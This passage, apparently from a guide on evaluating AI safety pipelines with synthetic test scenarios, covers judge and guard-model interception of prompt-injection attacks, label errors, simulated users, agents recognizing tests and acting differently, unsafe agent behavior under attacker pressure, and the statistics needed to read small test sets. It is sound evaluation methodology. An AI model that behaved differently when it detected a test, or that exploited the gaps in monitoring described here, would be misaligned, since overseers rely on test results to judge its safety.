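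The comparison shows that a judge can detect these attacks without having written them. But it doesn't show how large the bias could be, because nobody knows how GPT-4o-mini would have scored on attacks by another author. If it would have intercepted 85% of them in Chinese, for example, then familiarity added eight points to its score, which was still below Qwen3.5-9B's. The argument works only if the two judges are equally good at intercepting attacks that neither wrote.

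Qwen3.5-9B also blocks much more readily than GPT-4o-mini. It wrongly stopped 34.1% of the harmless Chinese calls, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that blocks so much will intercept many attacks regardless of who wrote them, so its interception rate is a poor baseline for measuring another judge's advantage.

Better evidence comes from 100 attacks that Ge took from InjecAgent, a separate test set. GPT-4o-mini intercepted all of them and Qwen3.5-9B intercepted 99. However, Ge showed the judges each malicious call in isolation, which may have made it easier to spot. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for differences between the judges.

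The question remains open for false alarms. GPT-4o-mini also generated the harmless calls, and it had the lowest false alarm rate of the five judges in both languages. Either familiarity with those calls or better judgment could explain that result. The InjecAgent attacks include no harmless cases, so they can't separate the two explanations. Ge acknowledges that doing so would take a new set of cases from another model. The uncertainty matters in practice because a low false alarm rate is GPT-4o-mini's main advantage over Qwen2.5-14B.

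A tester can separate a model's skill from its familiarity with its own text by having two models each write a set of cases and then judge both sets. Suppose model A raises fewer false alarms on its own harmless cases than on model B's. If B's cases are harder, B should also raise more false alarms on them than on A's. If B raises fewer, the models probably have an advantage on their own text.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used such a design with six models, which judged whether conversations came from a test or from real use. The models treated conversations from their own model family much like any others, but every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most realistic. The choice of which model writes the conversations can therefore change a test's results even when judges don't favor their own text.

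### Wrong or disputed labels

Ge checked the labels by inspecting a random sample of 108 calls, about 10% of the set, and found no errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3% in the whole set. As with Shire and Kim's harmless prompts, label errors at that rate matter most when the false alarm rate is low, such as GPT-4o-mini's 3.2% on the Chinese calls.

Someone who checks their own test set can find slips but not cases where another expert would disagree. In the invoice example, one expert might accept a payment to the supplier's old account, while another might insist that the assistant pay nothing until someone has phoned the supplier. It is better for two people to label the cases independently, without seeing the intended label or the pipeline's verdict. The tester can then report how often they agreed and give the results with and without the disputed cases.

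End-to-end outcomes can be just as debatable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people played customers of an airline or a shop and talked to a customer-service agent. An automatic check scored each conversation by comparing the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Among the conversations that failed this check, the customers rated 70.6% as successful, and among those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers' ratings weren't always correct, since a person may be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. But disagreement on this scale is a good reason to look for acceptable outcomes that the scenario's author didn't list.

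### Familiar cases and new ones

Two studies found that judges and guard models did much worse on newly written cases, and both leave the reason open.

Ge used 40 new malicious plugin calls, written directly in English, to check whether machine translation had made the attacks in the main English set easier to catch.

| Judge | Intercepted, 120 translated plugin attacks | Intercepted, 40 written in English | Difference |
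|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 82.5% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.3% | 75.0% | 13.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.5% | 60.0% | 17.5 points |

Translation may have left odd phrasing that made the judges more likely to flag the calls. But the 40 native-English calls are also different attacks, so they may just be harder to detect. The numbers are also small, with GPT-4o-mini missing seven attacks in each group. The comparison covers only plugin attacks and has no harmless calls, so it doesn't measure false alarms on native English. A cleaner test would have a person rewrite the translated calls in natural English and run both versions.

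*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) found a larger gap when it tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Part of such a gap can come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a model that rarely blocks anything will score better on the public set. Young's published figures allow an estimate of the share of harmful prompts that each model caught, but only as a range, because Young doesn't report how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each model got right.

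| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears when the harmless prompts are excluded. Qwen3Guard's drop remains large, so it was much worse at detecting the new harmful prompts.

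Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or on very similar ones, in which case its 91.0% partly reflects familiarity with them. Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder, even for a model that has seen neither set. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias toward attacks expected to succeed.

The design can't separate these readings because the two sets differ in both respects. Comparing models doesn't settle the question either, because Qwen3Guard may have seen more of the public prompts than Granite Guardian did, or it may be worse at handling whatever makes the new ones difficult. A better comparison would use new prompts that match the public ones in kind and difficulty, so that the two sets differ only in novelty.

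### Many variants of a few templates

Rewording old cases is an easier way to reduce the effect of memorization. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, exclude results on unchanged public test items from their safety scores because models may have memorized them. The scores instead use reworded versions of the items and longer scenarios built around the same requests.

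Rewriting a scenario can change its correct label. A person who compared a sample of the rewritten scenarios with the originals found that 83% still tested the same harm. If a rewritten scenario no longer asks for anything harmful but keeps the original label, a model that rightly helps may be counted as unsafe. The tester therefore has to recheck the labels after rewriting.

Variants can also make a test look larger than it is. Changing the supplier's name and the amount in the invoice scenario could produce 50 scenarios, but the permission check would handle them all the same way. The 5,874 tasks in *PropensityBench* are 979 scenarios, each combined with six kinds of pressure. Reports should give both numbers and show whether the failures come from many originals or only a few. Related cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and the next section explains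 how to allow for this.

Variants are most useful for testing consistency. Emmerson and colleagues also score each item by the model's worst response across the versions instead of its average. This lowered the scores of 18 models by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop is automatic, since the lowest of several scores can't be above their average. Still, if a pipeline blocks a request in four wordings and allows it in a fifth, the tester has found something to fix.

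### Simulated users who behave unlike people

Many end-to-end scenarios need a user who talks to the agent, and a language model usually plays that part. Zhou and colleagues ran the same 165 customer-service tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated users, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and quietly try another approach when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

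A safety pipeline could benefit in the same way, because comparing actions with a task is easier when the simulated user describes the task completely. The simulated patients in the study by Areias and colleagues may also have expressed their distress more clearly than real patients do, which would make the reported sensitivity of 0.92 too high. This would need to be checked, since Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations.

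No standard correction exists for the errors that simulated users introduce. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. They matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

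Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some habits became more realistic, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. The tester can then see whether the main conclusions still hold. People playing a role in a study aren't real customers either, but they are a useful check.

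### Models that recognize a test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. If it behaves better than usual, fewer harmful actions reach the judge and the pipeline looks safer than it is. The agent may also behave worse than usual if it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Their collection has 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers summarized the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

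The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was the best in its family, so models released since then may well be better.

These figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models also distinguish test prompts from real ones internally. In all six models it covers, a simple classifier using only the model's internal signals could separate the two with an AUROC above 0.7, but this doesn't show that the models change their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should specify which form of awareness they measure.

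A tester can apply the method of Li and colleagues to a new scenario set by mixing its records with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. The real records should come from the same model family as the agent, because the model that produced a record affects how realistic it looks. The tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a language model searches for such remarks and people review what it finds. An agent may recognize a test without mentioning it, so finding no remarks is weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test.

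If the agent often recognizes that it is being tested, the tester can remove obvious clues, such as placeholder names or an empty mailbox, and see whether its behavior changes. The tester can't remove every clue. According to the case study, many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't use models yet, so the task itself may reveal the test.

Component tests avoid part of the problem because a tester can show the judge a harmful action whether or not the agent would attempt it during a test. The judge might still recognize the case as artificial, but a permission check that only applies fixed rules cannot.

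### A generation procedure with several checks

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, describe a procedure that deals with several of these limits. They divided unsafe agent behavior into 16 kinds, such as exceeding one's authority or drifting away from the original goal. Experts wrote a specification and seven complete scenarios for each kind, and GPT-5.4 used these to generate 100 candidates for each kind. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the candidates, and fixed rules helped remove faulty ones and limit repetition of the same subjects and tools. The final set has 67 scenarios of each kind (60 generated and seven written by experts), or 1,072 in total.

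In one scenario, an assistant prepares building permits. According to a summary, the building has passed every inspection, but in the detailed records a fire-safety inspection is still pending. An attacker, also played by GPT-5.4, presses the assistant to rely on the summary. The outcome is unsafe if the assistant approves the permit.

Two students with backgrounds in AI reviewed 160 of the 960 generated scenarios, rating the risk label, the realism and the design of the tools from 1 to 5. In 95.9% of the reviews, all three ratings were at least 3 ("acceptable"). This result is encouraging, but the test wasn't strict. Each reviewer spent two hours on the task, or about 45 seconds per scenario. The researchers also took the first ten scenarios of each kind, in the order left by the filter, instead of a random sample. If that order reflected the quality scores, the sample would be better than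 the rest.

In a separate check of the grading, two people independently labeled each of 160 complete runs as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other on 80.0% of the runs, and their individual labels matched GPT-5.4's verdict about as often (78.1%). But on 19 of the 128 runs where both people gave the same label, GPT-5.4's verdict differed from theirs.

The procedure is most effective against missing kinds of case, because it uses equal quotas. Scenarios like the building permit one also make harm less obvious, since the agent has to compare two sources to discover it. The human reviews reveal label errors and disagreements.

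Dividing the roles only partly solves the problem of shared authorship. GPT-5.4 wrote most of the scenarios, built the simulated tools, played the attacker and served as the main judge. It wasn't among the 12 agents in the main test, which avoids the most direct conflict, and three other models checked its verdicts. A smaller concern is that Claude Opus 4.7 helped filter the scenarios, and the two Claude agents then had the lowest rates of unsafe behavior, both below 10%. That difference may well be real, and comparing each agent's results on the 112 expert scenarios with its results on the generated ones would be a simple check.

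The 960 generated scenarios also come from those 112, so they are not fully independent. The procedure does not check whether agents recognize that they are being tested. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that simulated environments can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real work, and they recommend moving selected scenarios to test versions of real applications.

### Claims that a synthetic set supports

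A synthetic scenario can prove that a fault exists. If the office assistant pays the fraudster even once, the pipeline can fail in that way, no matter how the tester came up with the invoice. The tester only has to confirm that the label is correct and that the test used the same configuration as the live system. A set of scenarios that produces no failures doesn't prove that the pipeline has no faults, because the set may lack the kind of case that would expose one.

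A synthetic set can also show that version B of a pipeline does better than version A on the cases in that set. Both versions face the same scenarios, so B doesn't gain from an easier set. Jia and colleagues, for example, ran every scenario with two sets of instructions and found that an explicit warning about safety limits reduced unsafe behavior in most agents. But the better version on one set may not do better on other cases. Qwen3Guard caught far more of Young's public harmful prompts than Granite Guardian did, but fewer of the new ones.

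Synthetic scenarios can also support a third claim, that the pipeline enforces a particular rule. If the permission check must hold every transfer to an unlisted account, invented transfers test it as well as real ones, and the tester can include unusual cases that might not occur for years. The claim is strongest for fixed rules, because a judge model that follows a policy in 200 scenarios may still break it in the next one.

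What a synthetic set cannot supply by itself is a failure rate in use. That rate depends on how common each kind of attack really is:

miss rate in use = sum over all kinds of attack of (share of real attacks × miss rate for that kind)

In Ge's tests, GPT-4o-mini missed about 5% of the main English attacks and 50% of the 30 evasive ones. At those rates, the overall miss rate would be 9.5% if evasive attacks made up a tenth of real attacks, and 27.5% if they made up half. The scenarios can't show the real share, because the tester decided how many attacks of each kind to write. Even with the right share, the estimate would be accurate only if the invented attacks of each kind were as hard to detect as the real ones.

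Test settings also affect the rate. When Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios, 43.3% ended in unsafe behavior with a limit of four exchanges between attacker and agent, and 49.4% did with a limit of ten. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in actual use, where nobody sets such a limit and most users aren't attackers.

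## Interpreting accuracy from a small set of scenarios

Suppose the invoice pipeline reaches the correct outcome in 18 of 20 scenarios. Its accuracy on that set is 90%, but another 20 scenarios of the same kinds would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. Most reports use a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests, each with a new set of scenarios. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, so it can't show whether invented scenarios resemble real use.

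### Intervals for 18 out of 20

The method most people learn first is the normal approximation. If p is the observed accuracy and n the number of cases, the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 18 correct out of 20, this gives 90% plus or minus 13.1 percentage points, or 76.9% to 103.1%. The upper limit is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the lower limit is too high.

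The Wilson interval takes a little more arithmetic. With z = 1.96:

center = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

Since z² is 3.84, z² ÷ n is 0.192. The center is (0.9 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.836, and the half-width is 1.644 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024) = 0.137. The interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. It contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 18 out of 20, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed one.

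The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. For a pipeline that got 18 scenarios right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 18 or more right is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 18 or fewer right is 2.5%. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.

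| Correct | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 76.9–103.1% | 69.9–97.2% | 68.3–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1–95.9% | 82.6–94.5% | 82.4–95.1% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies and 3, 10, 30 or 100 cases each, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 cases, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also fell short. Wilson intervals performed well even on the smallest sets, as did Bayesian intervals that initially treat every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

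Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these. For 18 correct out of 20, the choice makes little difference, since the Bayesian interval runs from 69.6% to 97.0%.

The normal approximation is least accurate near 100%, which is where a good pipeline should score. It estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a score that is high by chance also narrows the interval, and a perfect score gives it zero width. A pipeline with a true accuracy of 90% gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time, and the normal interval then misses the true value. Across all possible results, the normal interval contains the true accuracy in 87.6% of tests of this size, and the Wilson interval contains it in 95.7%.

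### Perfect scores and the rule of three

A test without a single miss still leaves room for a substantial miss rate. If a pipeline misses a share m of harmful cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. A common upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so:

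upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a pipeline misses none of 60 harmful cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 5% (4.9% without the approximation). Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 harmful cases without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Kaur (2026) arrives at the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Only harmful cases count, so if half of a set of 60 scenarios are harmless, the limit is about 10%.

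One miss raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473. The tester should choose the number in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the figure looks good invalidates the 95% guarantee.

Published intervals for perfect scores are often slightly wider than the rule of three gives. When GPT-4o-mini caught all 100 of the attacks that Ge took from InjecAgent, the exact 95% interval for its interception rate was 96.4% to 100%. That allows a miss rate of up to 3.6%, compared with 3% under the rule of three. The exact interval is wider because it is two-sided, with 2.5% for error at each end, while the rule of three is one-sided, with the whole 5% at one end. Either is acceptable if the report states which one it uses.

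Kaur also calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers could be either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds between the rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. The case for safety from very rare and very serious harms therefore has to rest mostly on evidence other than test scores.

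A small set of attacks that reliably defeat weak pipelines may be more informative than a large set that almost any pipeline would stop. Kaur gives the example of an attack procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and one time in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to try the procedure on both kinds of system to learn the real ones.

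A reported rate of zero can be impossible to interpret if the report doesn't say what it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure counts repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counts different tasks, each with 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. Some claims give no denominator. A bare "0%" might mean no misses in 20 cases, which allows a miss rate as high as 14%. It might also mean four misses in 1,000, rounded down, which is much better evidence because it allows a rate of only about 0.9%.

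### What a reported range may mean

Reports often give accuracy as a range, such as "70–100%", without explaining what varies between the two ends.

| The range covers | Example | It tends to widen with |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of scenario | Lowest and highest score among ten kinds of attack | More categories, or fewer cases in each |
| Models | 93.0–98.5% of attacks intercepted by Ge's five judges in two languages | More models |
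| Repeated runs | Worst and best of five runs on the same scenarios | More runs, or more random behavior |
| Chance in the choice of cases (a confidence interval) | 7.2–29.1% for false alarms in Ge's end-to-end test | Fewer cases |

A confidence interval narrows as the tester adds cases, whereas the range from the lowest to the highest result can only stay the same or widen as the tester adds categories, models or runs. Both ends of the range are also estimates with their own confidence intervals. For example, the lower end of Ge's range, GPT-4o-mini's 93.0% on the Chinese attacks, has a Wilson interval from 90.3% to 95.0%.

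Chance alone can produce a wide range across categories. Consider a test with ten categories of ten scenarios each, and suppose the pipeline's true accuracy is 90% in every one of them. The number of errors in a category then follows a binomial distribution:

- The chance of three or more errors, a score of 70% or less, is 7.0% for one category. The chance that at least one of the ten scores this low is 1 − 0.930¹⁰, or about 52%.
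- The chance of no errors is 34.9% for one category. The chance that at least one of the ten scores 100% is 1 − 0.651¹⁰, or about 99%.

In about half of such tests, the scores would range from 70% or lower up to 100% even though the pipeline is equally good at everything, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that it had a weak spot.

The Wilson interval for the worst category would encourage this mistake. The interval is meant for a category chosen before the test, and the lowest of ten results is more likely to be low by chance than the result for a category chosen in advance. For 7 out of 10, the interval runs from 40% to 89%, which seems to rule out a true accuracy of 90%.

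A tester can use a simulation to check whether the spread between categories is larger than chance would explain. The tester pools the 100 outcomes, splits them at random into ten groups of ten, and records the gap between the best and worst groups. After several thousand repetitions, the share of gaps at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If the result is still unclear, the tester can write new scenarios for the suspicious category and score only those.

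Differences in accuracy between categories may reflect a real weakness even when chance could explain them. A tester needs about 62 cases in each of two categories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70% accuracy at the usual 5% significance threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government institutes, recommends this kind of power analysis when choosing a benchmark, but does not cover how to interpret results.

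### Related cases and repeated runs

All the calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. Variants of one template aren't, because a pipeline that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. The within-template correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if variants of the same template are no more alike in outcome than any other cases, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With m variants of each template, the effective sample size is:

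effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Kohli used this formula to count effective judges. For 10 templates with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template, it gives 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18 independent cases. If 90 of the 100 cases are correct, accounting for the correlation widens the Wilson interval from 83–94% to 69–97%, which is about as wide as the interval for 18 correct out of 20. With the same correlation, catching all of 100 harmful cases would rule out only miss rates above 15%, rather than all those above 3%.

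If results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, each template provides at most as much information as two independent cases. Ten templates therefore provide no more than 20 cases' worth, however many variants the tester writes.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, derives an average of about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the average correlation between questions from the same rule was 0.896. The published figures imply a total of about 5,200 questions, but at that correlation these provide only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the correlation increases the 95% margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models, whose scores are within one point of one another, become indistinguishable.

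Repeated runs of one scenario tend to give the same result. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so five runs gave about as much information as 1.3 independent problems.

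Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14% compared with a single run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues therefore recommend doing two or three runs to measure the variation and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Repetition could help more for an agent in a long conversation, where behavior varies more. The gain also depends on the model's temperature, which the researchers set fairly low, at 0.3.

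Asking a judge model to rate the same item again also adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but they can't remove the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from having a limited number of questions.

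Pooling all the runs into one large sample doesn't give the right interval for either question. In the programming study, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set of 99. The interval that is too narrow is the more dangerous error, because a safety team usually cares about new cases.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a more flexible method, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is, and it separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. For example, AI models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions of formal logic, but their answers to any one table problem were more consistent across runs. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, but it requires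 more assumptions.

The demonstration covers 22 language models on three benchmarks. A team with one pipeline and 20 scenarios has far less data for estimating difficulty, so its interval could depend heavily on the assumptions it chooses. Bowyer and colleagues tested simpler methods on small sets of related questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage, and they provide code for it. A tester who wants to avoid such models can report two intervals, one that treats all cases as independent and one that counts each template once, since the right interval normally falls between them.

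### Sixty safe runs on six scenarios

A joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea shows how much results depend on the unit counted. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., June 2026) reports how three agent models handled 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or processing a refund. Nobody attacked the agents, but the files contained information they shouldn't pass on, such as passwords, health details or notes about possible legal action. The test concerned agents rather than safety pipelines, but the same counting problem applies to both.

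Each institute wrote six scenarios and built its own test environment, then ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each model. Each model therefore attempted 240 runs in all, and every figure based on "60 runs" covers only six scenarios. A judge model marked each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a run was fully safe if it met every safety criterion that applied. The table shows the fully safe runs of Model B, the safest of the three.

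| Scenarios | Singapore's environment | South Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| South Korea's six | 33 of 55 | 27 of 51 |

The 60 safe runs out of 60 support several limits, each for a different claim:

- Averaged over these six scenarios, Model B's rate of unsafe runs is probably below 5%. This is the rule of three with 60 runs.
- In any one of the scenarios, the rate could be as high as 26%, because ten safe runs are the only evidence about it.
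- Among new scenarios of the same sort, Model B might handle up to 39% unsafely. This limit counts each scenario once, as if the agent always did the same thing in it.

Even with no errors on any of the 12 scenarios, the last limit would have fallen only to 22%. Real agents vary between runs, so counting each scenario once is somewhat too cautious, but treating 60 runs as 60 different scenarios is much too optimistic.

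On the other six scenarios, which came from South Korea, Model B broke at least one safety criterion in 22 of 55 runs (40%) in the same environment. These scenarios weren't a random draw from the same population as Singapore's, and several required the agent to turn internal information into something public, which may be harder. But a company that read "60 out of 60" as a limit of 5% for office work in general would have wrongly applied that limit to them too.

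The environment also affected the results. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B completed the task fully correctly in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment and in 21 of 60 in South Korea's, although both institutes used the same judge model and the same model to play the user. An interval calculated from one environment doesn't include this variation.

### Risks that a run never reached

An agent can look safe because it failed before it could do harm. For example, a criterion in the joint test might require that an email contain no health information, but this can't be tested if the agent never sends the email. Baek and colleagues marked such criteria "not applicable", left them out of the safety score, and reported how often this happened.

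For Model C on South Korea's scenarios in South Korea's environment, 67 of 350 safety criteria were not applicable. It met 227 of the other 283, for a score of 80.2%. If it had met all 67, its score would have been 84.0%, and if it had met none, 64.9%. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the missing evidence could change the score. Singapore's environment also dropped runs that reached a step limit, which is why Model B's total there is 55 rather than 60.

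Deciding what counts as "not applicable" takes judgment. In one run, an agent had to summarize a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge model labeled the run safe because the agent had never opened the sensitive text. The human reviewer preferred "not applicable" because the run gave no evidence of whether the agent would have removed the data. The reviewer's label is better for estimating safety, because an agent that becomes more capable will eventually open the issues.

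Such cases can make up a large part of a test. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the judge model classified about 35% to 49% of tasks as failing before the agent reached a point where it could do harm, often because it couldn't log in or navigate a website. The rates of unsafe behavior, from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini, exclude these tasks. Including them in the denominator would have made the agents look much safer.

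Scenarios in which the agent never attempts the harmful action also reduce the sample size for the judge and the permission check. If a pipeline has no misses in 20 harmful scenarios but the agent never attempted the harmful action in eight of them, the judge and the permission check were tested on only 12. The upper limit on their joint miss rate is then 22%, not 14%. The 14% limit still applies to the whole system, including the agent, so a report can give both limits if it labels them.

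### The mix of harmful and harmless cases

The miss rate and the false alarm rate each need their own interval, based on their own number of cases. If 10 of the 20 scenarios are harmful and both errors are misses, the pipeline caught 8 of 10 harmful cases. The Wilson interval for its sensitivity then runs from 49% to 94%.

Accuracy depends on prevalence, the share of harmful cases among all cases. With specificity equal to one minus the false alarm rate:

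accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The positive predictive value, or the share of flags that are correct, depends on prevalence too:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

The table applies both formulas to a pipeline with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
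|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 34.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 4.6% |

The pipeline is the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 cases include 100 harmful ones, and the pipeline catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so reviewers will see about 21 false alarms for every harmful case it catches. A program that let everything through would be 99% accurate on the same traffic.

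Ge makes this calculation for the judges and cascades in the March study.

| Chinese test set | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 34.8% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.7% | 60.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 71.8% | 32.8% |

At 1% prevalence, even the best cascade would be wrong in about two-thirds of its blocks. Ge concludes that the judge shouldn't be the only safeguard, and that people or an automatic rollback should handle its blocks. The 1% is an assumption about ordinary use. In a service that attackers rarely target, prevalence could be much lower, and the cascade would then raise more false alarms for each attack it catches.

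When harmful cases are rare, the positive predictive value depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, which small tests estimate imprecisely. In Ge's end-to-end test, the pipeline caught 96% of the attacks and stopped 8 of 50 harmless calls. At 1% prevalence, those rates give a positive predictive value of 5.7%. The interval for the false alarm rate runs from 7.2% to 29.1%, so the positive predictive value could be between about 12% and 3%.

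A perfect record on a few harmless scenarios leaves even more room for doubt. If a pipeline has a sensitivity of 95% and raises no false alarms in 20 harmless scenarios, its false alarm rate could still be 14%. If only 1% of the cases it sees in use are harmful, as few as 6% of its flags might then be correct. To be confident that at least half of its flags are correct, the tester would need about 310 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. A test set therefore often needs more harmless scenarios than harmful ones.

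### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

When a team changes a judge's prompt, running the old and new versions on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets a harder set. The tester has to keep each version's result for every scenario, since two overall scores aren't enough for this comparison.

Suppose version A stops 80 of 100 harmful scenarios and version B stops 88. These totals could come from very different results.

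| | Both stop it | Only A stops it | Only B stops it | Neither stops it |
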